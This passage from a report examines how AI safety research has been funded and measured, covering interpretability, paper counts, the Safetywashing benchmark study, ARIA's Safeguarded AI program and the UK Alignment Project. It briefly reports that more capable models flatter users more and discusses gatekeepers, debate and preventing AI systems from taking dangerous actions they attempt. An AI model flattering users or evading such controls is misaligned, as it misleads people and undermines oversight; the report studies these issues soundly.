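The organizers accepted the broader point, writing in *Inverse Scaling* that their tasks had helped researchers discover trends that reverse as models grow, and that such trends are less reliable for prediction than people had thought. So the prize produced a finding that other researchers used, although not the one the organizers had hoped for. The published results do not show whether the entrants stayed with safety research. A contest that pays for finding a problem costs little and brings quick answers, but it gives nobody a reason to keep working on the problem once the prizes are awarded.

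### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability, the largest area of safety research, grew mostly without grants of this kind. Its researchers reverse-engineer trained networks, working out what they compute from their internal connections. Chris Olah and colleagues developed the approach at Google and then at OpenAI, where they published a series of articles on "circuits" in 2020. A circuit is a small group of connected units that does an identifiable job, such as combining detectors for wheels and windows into a detector for cars. Olah cofounded Anthropic in 2021 and applied the approach to language models.

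One of his group's early results, on parts of language models it named induction heads, shows what such an explanation looks like. When a text has mentioned "Mrs. Okafor" and later reaches "Mrs." again, an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor". Another part of the model has already marked each word with information about the word before it. The induction head uses these marks to find the word that followed the earlier "Mrs." and raises the probability that it comes next. Researchers can check this by switching the head off and seeing whether the model still completes the name.

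As with the speech tests, outsiders could join this work without a grant, since many experiments need only a small model and one graphics chip, but here there was no common score for ranking their results. Neel Nanda, who had worked in Olah's group, released free software and tutorials and published lists of open problems. He later joined Google DeepMind and has trained many newcomers through MATS.

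The comparison with the grant programs is imperfect because philanthropic money also supported this work. Open Philanthropy supported MATS, and in 2021 it issued a call for proposals that included interpretability, for which Olah wrote the description. There the funder followed a company researcher's agenda, as DARPA had followed Koller's.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 2,328 safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. Of these, 657 are on interpretability, more than on any other topic. Adversarial robustness, which DARPA had backed since 2019, was the largest topic until interpretability passed it in 2023. Multi-agent safety, the Cooperative AI Foundation's subject, had 45 papers. The interpretability category covers more than mechanistic interpretability, and its lead may owe more to low costs and company interest than to how it was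 funded. But its growth shows that a safety topic can spread fast when a few company researchers publish their methods and others can repeat them cheaply.

### How large the field is

The size of safety research depends on what one includes, and the three main counts include very different things.

| Count | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 55,794 at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Risks from advanced systems, including misalignment | From 0.3% to 8.3% of papers |
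| Silva | 69,290 at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | From 0.5% to 6.4% of papers |
| ETO | AI research with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | Anything commonly linked to safety or security | About 45,000 articles, or 2% |

The first two counts agree closely where they overlap, giving 6.1 and 6.4 percent for 2025, although they cover different conferences. Silva (2026) stresses in *Whose Safety?* that the main design decision was the definition given to the language model that sorted the papers. The third count, *Still a drop in the bucket* from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), found that safety research had grown 312 percent in five years. For 2019 to 2023, the conference count found a total of 215 safety papers, while ETO found tens of thousands. Most of that difference comes from ETO's much larger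 collection, and some from its deliberately broad definition.

Which funders look successful also depends on the definition of safety research. Both conference counts put explainable AI and the robustness of ordinary models in a separate class, so they exclude most of the research that followed DARPA's Explainable AI program. ETO's definition probably includes a good deal of it. Silva objects to whom the accepted definition leaves out. Only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of papers on AI ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva concludes that the definition treats some people's injuries as catastrophe and others' as bias. Silva argues that this matters even if ethics papers cover those harms, because money and political attention have moved toward work labeled "safety".

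About 1,100 people worked full time at organizations known for AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research. These figures come largely from the organizations' websites and leave out most academics who work on safety without using the label. The Berkeley center was listed as having ten people, but one of its members said the number should have been about 18.

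#### What the growth owes to funders

The conference count includes nine safety papers from 2019 and 999 from 2026, even though it omits the 2026 NeurIPS conference. If safety had kept its 2019 share while the conferences grew, there would have been about 40 in 2026. By this rough calculation, general growth explains very little of the rise, unlike in the invented example at the start of this report.

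Funders explain more of it, but still a minority. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a connection to a known safety organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked had one, or 16 percent. Over the whole period, Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgments of 120 papers and FLI in those of eight. These counts are lower bounds because the search missed perhaps a tenth of the connections. They also leave out people whom a program influenced without paying them, which is how DARPA's speech tests had most of their effect abroad.

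The timing also suggests that the companies drove the growth in safety research. Safety's share of papers almost tripled between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5 to 4.2 percent. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and any university group could then study a system whose failures mattered to millions of people. NSF made its first safety awards in late 2023, too late to have produced many of the 2024 papers.

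Some of the rise may also come from relabeling, which software can't detect from titles and abstracts alone. A researcher who made a model follow instructions better might have described that work as "usefulness" in 2019 and "alignment" in 2024.

### Measuring relabeling

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, offers a way to measure part of this problem. It defines safetywashing as presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety, and it tests whether the scores used to claim such progress rise whenever models get more capable. If a score does, a company can raise it simply by building a bigger model.

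They first needed a single measure of capability. They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary tests, including HellaSwag and the Allen Institute's science questions, and put all the scores on a common scale. A standard statistical procedure then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This one combination captured about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. Then, for each safety benchmark, they calculated

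capabilities correlation = rank correlation, across models, of capabilities score and safety score

after turning the safety scores around where necessary so that higher always meant safer. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models. It is 100 percent if the most capable model is also the safest, the second most capable is second safest, and so on, and −100 percent if the order is exactly reversed. Two ordinary capability tests correlated at 67.5 percent on average, so a safety benchmark with a figure that high is hard to distinguish from one more capability test. Ren and colleagues counted anything under 40 percent as low.

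| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions on long texts; used to study oversight of AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
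| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely, including TruthfulQA, which the FLI grantee Evans had helped create, and MT-Bench, which measures roughly what training on human preferences improves. Default progress was making things worse on the measures at the bottom of the table, where more capable models flattered users more and knew more that would help someone make a weapon.

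#### Two ways to score confidence

One example explains how a safety measure can turn into a capability measure without anyone intending it. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. The score has two parts:

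Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

where p is the model's actual accuracy at each level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 90 percent sure and right 90 percent of the time, while another is always 60 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. But the second part is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. The more accurate model gets a much better Brier score even though it is no more honest about its uncertainty. Across language models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent, and that of a measure using only the calibration part was 20.1 percent.

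#### What the study measured, and the replies

Ren and colleagues trace safetywashing to the reputation of famous safety teams, corporate public relations, and researchers who describe capability work as safety "to appeal to grantmakers", but they measured none of the three. Their correlations show that relabeling would be easy on about half of the benchmarks, but not how often it has happened. They also point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. The Center for AI Safety had helped build some of the tests that came out well, including WMDP, but self-interest does not explain the pattern, because Hendrycks had also led the work on ETHICS, which came out badly.

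Critics on AI safety forums raised a harder objection. Developers have put more safety work into newer, more capable models, so a benchmark might track capability because safety research succeeded and companies used it. The study contains some evidence against this. Among models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants, the stage where developers do much of their safety work, scores still correlated with capability at 64.2 percent on MT-Bench and 69.7 percent on TruthfulQA. But TruthfulQA scores rose faster with capability among the chat models, as one would expect if the extra training had contributed to the rise.

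Another reply is that the correlation is real but doesn't matter, because work that improves along with capability may still be necessary for safety. People supervising a system more capable than they are need a way to check its answers, and a method for doing that will probably make the system more useful too. Training on human preferences, for example, made models both more helpful and easier to direct. On this view, a funder who rules out anything that also raises capability would rule out some of the most important safety research.

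Ren and colleagues would answer that companies will do such work anyway, and that safety researchers should turn to problems that will persist as models grow. The disagreement is about how much progress will happen without safety funding. If a property improves reliably with scale, funding work on it changes little. But a high correlation between capability and a safety score shows only that more capable models tend to score higher. The best model may still not be good enough, and the improvement may come after someone has relied on it. A low rate of false answers in a powerful system may also do more harm than a high rate in a weak one.

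The study also compares different models, while much safety research changes one model and measures the difference. If a new training method raises a fixed model's TruthfulQA score, the gain did not come from making the model bigger. Ren and colleagues agree that holding the model constant would solve the problem, but say researchers have tended to abandon such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

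#### Follow-up work, 2026

Later studies suggest that the problem goes beyond capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks to see whether those with the same label ranked models in the same order. Capability benchmarks usually did, but safety benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often did not, and some pairs gave nearly unrelated or even opposite rankings. Two researchers could therefore both report progress on "refusal" while measuring different things.

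*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined tests of AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions, and found that the choice of score can determine whether a safety test tracks capability. R-Judge asks a model whether an agent's recorded actions were safe. Models' overall accuracy, with safe and unsafe records weighted equally, correlated with general knowledge at 0.71, but their accuracy on safe records alone correlated at 0.16. The benchmark's official score has a worse flaw, because about 53 percent of the records are unsafe and a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69, a higher score than five of the 21 models tested received.

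Wang and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with the smaller numbers in the earlier study by Ren and colleagues. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw a strong trade-off between two safety tests, a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 produced a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues had a larger sample of 26 chat models, and their figures of 80 percent or more are very unlikely to be due to chance, but those around 30 percent could easily change with another set of models.

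*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that part of the difficulty of measuring safety is inherent. A safety test judges whether what a model can do is acceptable, whereas a capability test only describes it. GPT-5 writes better than GPT-2, and the same abilities could let it help with a weapon that GPT-2 could not describe. Speech researchers in the 1980s could accept word error rate despite their other disagreements because they agreed on what a correct transcript was. Safety researchers have no such score, so funders cannot yet use one to distinguish grantees who have made progress from those who have only changed their terminology.

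## Government and philanthropic safety programs, 2024–2026

The British government soon committed much more to AI safety research than the $20 million in NSF's program, through two agencies that work very differently. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament modeled on DARPA, allocated £59 million to one director's plan for AI with mathematical safety guarantees. The AI Security Institute, a research team inside the government's technology department, asked scientists in many disciplines how they could help and funded 60 projects.

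### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed ARIA's program and became its first director. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that developers' checks on their models give too little assurance. Developers try a finite list of questions or ask skilled people to provoke bad behavior. A failure proves there is a problem, but a clean result is little evidence about the many uses nobody tried. He wanted guarantees that cover every situation within stated limits.

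He proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. Large pretrained models would help experts write a mathematical model of the system's setting, such as a power grid, and a specification of what counts as safe there. The pretrained models would also search for a proof that the system meets the specification. A small, separately verified program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

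An invented example shows how a proof can cover more cases than any test. Suppose a controller halves any error in a grid's frequency each second, while outside disturbances can add at most 1 unit. If the error is at most 2 units now, then a second later it is at most

0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2

so it can never exceed 2. The statement that an error of 2 or less stays at 2 or less is a simple certificate, a piece of evidence that is easy to check even if it was hard to find. But the guarantee depends on the model. If a storm can add 1.5 units, the same sum gives 2.5 and the proof fails. Dalrymple therefore wanted people to audit the models, software to watch for signs that the real system was departing from them, and a more cautious backup controller to take over when a proof failed.

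Real systems also involve chance, so his specifications limit a probability. One has roughly this form:

P(the AI's control injures someone who would have been safe if it had done nothing) ≤ ε

Here ε is an acceptable level of risk, which social scientists in the program would help the affected groups to agree on.

The program was also meant to change opinion. Dalrymple thought governments and companies might agree to use very powerful AI only behind gatekeepers if they came to believe that this approach could make such AI safe within 15 years and would deliver more than 5 percent of unrestricted AI's economic value along the way. Each of the program's three technical areas therefore challenged something skeptics believed.

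| Technical area | Skeptics' claim | Planned demonstration | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can specify real-world safety mathematically | A language and software for models, specifications and proofs | Expanded and renamed Tooling |
| Machine learning | Provably safe AI would cost too much to compete | A controller that beats uncertified ones in simulation | Canceled |
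| Applications | Nobody would use such systems | A working deployment in an organization | Redirected to cybersecurity |

ARIA began with mathematical theory, and its *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects at universities and small organizations. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025), the agency offered a further £14.2 million to three to six teams of software developers. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams began work on applications in April 2025. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains to find out where guarantees would be useful.

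### Why ARIA stopped the machine-learning work

ARIA planned to give the £18 million for machine learning to a single nonprofit. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. In November 2025, ARIA announced that it would not choose a winner.

Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Shortly before the deadline, he told two colleagues that he would more likely than not reject every proposal, because he now expected many of the capabilities he had planned to fund to "come online soon by default". ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition at once, which Dalrymple had not thought of doing so late, and the chief executive agreed.

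Dalrymple's evidence came partly from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete. The last four or five leading models had all done better than he had expected, so he treated this as a trend. He made this judgment about default progress before ARIA had awarded the money.

### The turn to cybersecurity

In 2026 Dalrymple became the program's technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, took over as director and published a new plan in May. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann notes that AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it. The program aims to close this gap with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification.

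The £18 million went to the tools. Existing proof software suits people working on one file at a time, but Ammann wants software for large groups of AI agents working in parallel. One idea is a database that accepts a theorem only if it has a valid proof, so that agents can safely build on one another's results. People would focus on the specifications, since even a correct proof is useless if the requirement is wrong. The program ends in 2027.

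The first applications are in cybersecurity, partly because an earlier DARPA program, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, showed that formally verified software could resist determined attackers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Kathleen Fisher, who led that program, is now ARIA's chief executive. The effort of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the software, but Ammann expects AI to change that. ARIA also argues that attackers have the advantage, because defenders must secure every entry point while an attacker needs only one.

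ARIA offered £20 million for this work in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* and later awarded £22 million to eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate group attacks what they build. A further call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

ARIA also canceled the second phase of the original applications work, on settings such as energy grids, though the nine teams could finish the first. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved a hypothesis behind the plan, that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. If anyone can use a powerful model directly, putting some copies behind gatekeepers protects people much less. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.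 But ARIA goes too far in calling the hypothesis false, since leading companies withhold some of their strongest models for long periods.

### A sound early stop or a misjudged gap

ARIA has a good case for canceling the machine-learning phase. Its programs are supposed to pursue goals that are "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention", and its director no longer believed this one qualified. Unlike DARPA with its expert-system shell in the 1980s, ARIA stopped after paying only for planning grants. AI has also kept improving quickly at mathematics. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points in a plane.

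But the original design should have given more weight to the speed of AI progress. Dalrymple planned from the start to adapt the companies' own models, so how fast they would improve was perhaps the most important thing to predict. Some early evidence came in July 2024, five months after he published the first version of the plan, when Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof system, which writes machine-checked proofs, had helped it reach silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

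The cancellation may also have gone too far. Dalrymple expected "many" of the capabilities by default, not all of them. The canceled work had four objectives:

- turning experts' knowledge into formal models;
- reasoning consistently about probabilities;
- proving that a plan or action is safe;
- training controllers that are easy to verify.

Companies have strong reasons to improve at formal models and proofs, which help with mathematics and software, but much less reason to train a power-grid controller in a form that suits a proof. If nobody else does this work, ARIA will have canceled the part of the phase that most needed public money.

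The decision to stop seems better supported than the original forecast, but ARIA is the main source on both, and a funder has an interest in presenting a change of plan as foresight. A fairer test will be possible when the program ends in 2027. If general models can by then produce and check safety proofs for systems that involve chance and physical machinery, without special training, Dalrymple will have been right about default progress.

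Under the new plan, ARIA will release its tools freely and hopes AI companies will use them to train models, because a proof checker is hard for a model to cheat. The companies may overtake the cybersecurity projects too if they would have trained their models on formal verification anyway. But if they do it because ARIA's tools made it easy, the program will have influenced companies it did not fund. Ammann treats the pace of progress as an open question and plans to reset the program's goals regularly.

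### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier.

The Institute did not prescribe a solution. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, it defined the subject by two questions:

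1. How can people prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems attempt them?
2. How can developers design systems that do not attempt such actions?

It divided these into questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental, and suggested that readers go straight to their own field. It would also consider projects that addressed either question in another way.

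In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, then the Institute's chief scientist, posted on an online forum for users of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and invited its users to a conference in London that October. He wrote that the project aimed to get more theorists and verification experts working on safety, "including people who have not worked in the space before" (Irving 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*).

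The list included complexity theorists, who study how a weak checker can test the claims of a much more powerful party that it does not trust. People will be in a similar position when they supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In debate, one proposed method, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Theorists can try to prove when the honest side will win, which is probably an easier first step for them than learning to run experiments on language models.

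#### Who could win

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* welcomed people "just beginning to explore" alignment. But reviewers judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, and gave no credit for being new to the subject. Applicants also had to list up to five earlier outputs relevant to the proposed research. An economist could list economics papers, but this requirement was easier to meet for people who already worked on alignment.

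The Institute reduced this advantage by splitting the application into two stages. The first stage required only short statements, including 500 words on the problem and how the applicant would solve it. Applicants who passed had four weeks to develop a full proposal with one of the Institute's researchers, so a newcomer with a good idea could get expert help before the final decision.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is less than 8 percent of all applications and about 59 percent of those shortlisted. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported in February 2026 that the winners came from only eight countries.

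By then the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million in its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*), and Microsoft and several others also joined the existing backers, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and CIFAR. The average award was about £450,000, several times the average in the Future of Life Institute's first round and enough to employ researchers for a few years.

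#### The second round

Both February announcements promised a second round in summer 2026, but there is no sign that it opened. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now carries a notice, without explanation, that applications are closed and a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though the Institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Several people who ran the project left during 2026. Irving and two colleagues from the Institute's alignment team founded an organization, now called Resolution, with researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies mathematical learning theory to safety. Resolution will be based in Berkeley, California, and aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. The departures may explain the missing round, but neither organization has said so. The departures also affect the first round, because the Institute had promised winners ongoing advice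 from its alignment team.

When Irving left, he took much of the research agenda with him, whereas a departing DARPA manager's contracts usually pass to a successor. Resolution plans to use its own staff to work on several theoretical subjects that the Alignment Project had promoted, including debate and learning theory. Its founders do not currently plan to train early-career researchers, and they acknowledge that competing for experienced ones may hurt the field.

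### Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research, with more available for strong enough proposals. It described 21 research areas in detail and asked applicants to start with an outline of at most 300 words. Grants could pay for anything from a single project's expenses to a new research organization.

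The same month, Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 projects on the basic science of AI safety. The winners received up to $500,000 each and computing support. They included Yoshua Bengio and the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, who both already worked on safety and later advised the Alignment Project.

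The funders differed in how they chose topics. ARIA began with one proposed solution and asked researchers to develop its parts. Open Philanthropy described lines of research that specialists already considered promising, which gave newcomers examples to follow but best suited people who knew the literature. The Alignment Project's two questions left the most room for outsiders, but also for applicants who wanted to tie existing work to safety by adding a few sentences.

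Only one of the UK AI Security Institute's programs explicitly ruled out funding research that would have happened anyway. The Institute's *Grants* describes this program, the Challenge Fund, as offering awards of up to £200,000 for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". ARIA applies a similar test to whole programs. But applicants can easily claim that a project depends on the grant, and reviewers have few ways to check.

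The funders also differ in what they can do after a grant ends. Alignment Project winners submit a final report, which the Institute checks against the agreed results. ARIA expects others to build on its free tools, though Ammann says the program still has to work out who will maintain them. Coefficient Giving has no fixed end date and can keep renewing its support. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, from the new organization Resolution, reports $108 million in firm funding and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. At OpenAI's exchange rate, the firm funding alone is about three times what the Alignment Project gave to 60 projects. A researcher who wants to stay in alignment after a British grant ends may therefore depend on American philanthropy.

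### What recipients had worked on before

Nobody appears to have compared recipients' research before and after funding in any of these programs. The published lists are only partial evidence, but they suggest that many recipients proposed extensions of their existing work.

Among ARIA's theorists, Alessandro Abate of Oxford and Mirco Giacobbe of Birmingham lead projects on proofs about AI systems and on a type of certificate. They had already published a paper on certificates together in 2021, which used neural networks to find proofs of stability and is on Ammann's reading list. Several other projects, such as "Profunctors: A unified semantics for safeguarded AI", link the program's subject to an established topic. Profunctors are a standard concept in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate. The title alone doesn't show whether the research changed.

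Two ARIA researchers show a small sign of movement too. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers lead separate projects on category theory, and in April 2026 they published a joint paper on combining Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system will settle down. This could be a new application that the program encouraged, but Myers had published on the category theory of dynamical systems in 2020, so he had not moved far.

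ARIA has more power than most funders to change its grantees' direction. Dalrymple planned to reconsider the theorists' problems as often as monthly and to judge the theorists largely by whether they built on one another's work. Seven of the 22 theory projects are now closed, but some may have finished, so the closures do not show how often he used that power.

The Alignment Project has described three of its 60 awards in detail, and they differ in how far the researchers had to move from their earlier work. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded shortly before the call opened, is continuing work on a system it was already developing. Bengio advised the project on its research focus, though separate reviewers assessed the proposals. Eva Silverstein, a physicist at Stanford, is testing a training method she had already helped develop, now with the aim of making AI more predictable. The economists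 Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying their work on incentives and information to the control of AI. They look most like the outsiders the project wanted, since they are using their own methods on a problem that seems new to them. However, these three awards are a poor sample of the 60 because the Institute chose which ones to publicize.

### How existing records could measure the effect

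The Alignment Project could provide much better evidence, because its selection process sorted applicants into groups that can be compared. An evaluator could compare the 60 winners with the 41 applicants rejected after reaching the shortlist, the 700 or so rejected at the first stage, and similar researchers who never applied. This resembles the Swedish comparison of winners and rejected applicants, but adds a group that received expert help and no money.

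The first step would be to list everything each applicant published from 2021 to the September 10, 2025 deadline. Applicants gave the Institute links to an ORCID or Google Scholar profile, which lists a researcher's publications, or to LinkedIn. The evaluator should use the full lists, not just the five outputs applicants chose for their relevance.

For each rejected applicant, the evaluator would then find about five non-applicants in the same discipline with similar seniority, output and earlier interest in alignment. Matching by discipline is essential because safety research is growing so fast that many researchers would have moved toward it without a call for proposals.

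The outcome would be the share of each person's papers that address either of the Institute's two questions. Software could sort the papers, but it would also count work that had only been relabeled to fit. Readers who do not know which group an author belongs to should therefore check a random sample, with acknowledgments removed, and judge each paper by its problem and result instead of its vocabulary. The original applications could also provide good evidence of relabeling, if a person's 500-word statement closely matches the call but their later papers continue the earlier ones unchanged.

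The first measurement would come in February 2028, two years after the awards, when many projects will still be running or have just ended. It could show whether the funding changed what recipients worked on while they had it. A second measurement, in February 2031, could show whether they stayed in the field. AI researchers usually post papers before formal publication, so a two-year measurement should capture more of their work than it would in biomedicine.

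#### What the numbers could detect

A study can miss a real effect if its groups are too small. By the usual standard, researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The smallest difference they can then detect, in standard deviations, is about

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. If one person led each application, the Alignment Project would give these results.

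| Comparison | What it estimates | People | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners and rejected shortlisted applicants | Funding effect | 60 and 41 | 0.57 |
| Winners and all rejected applicants | Funding effect, with less similar groups | 60 and 740 | 0.38 |
| All rejected applicants and matched non-applicants | Application effect | 740 and 3,700 | 0.11 |

The study could barely detect an application effect of 0.12, the size found in Sweden. It could detect a funding effect only if the effect was large enough to move a typical researcher from the middle of the group to about the 72nd percentile. If people's earlier papers predicted half the variation in their later ones, controlling for the earlier papers would lower each figure in the last column by about 30 percent. Including applicants to the Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences calls would help more, since quadrupling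 the number of people in each group would halve the smallest detectable difference.

The shortlist could also help show whether applying changes what researchers work on or whether the call attracted people who were already changing direction. Most rejected applicants had written only short statements, while the 41 had spent four weeks planning a project with an expert. If planning changes what researchers do, the 41 should move further toward alignment than applicants who were rejected at the first stage and began equally close to it. The comparison would be imperfect because reviewers chose the 41 for qualities that the records may not capture.

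ARIA accidentally created a cleaner but much smaller test. Up to five teams spent three and a half months planning the machine-learning work, but none of them won, regardless of the quality of their proposals. If they went on to do similar research with other money, the planning or their earlier interests must have been enough to lead them to it without winning. There are too few teams for statistical analysis, but an evaluator could interview all of them and read everything they published.

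Tracking publications would still miss people who move to companies, so the evaluator should also record jobs. The Institute could use the final reports to collect the names of students and postdocs hired on the grants. Applicants from companies and nonprofits may have few papers at any stage, so the evaluator would have to judge their work from other records.

Outsiders could do only part of this study. The winners' names are public and publication records are dated, so in 2028 anyone could still reconstruct the winners' earlier work, but the rejected applicants' names and the reviewers' judgments are in the Institute's files. Applicants agreed that the Institute and its partners could process their data under data-protection law, but the Institute would have to decide whether this consent covers a study of their later careers.
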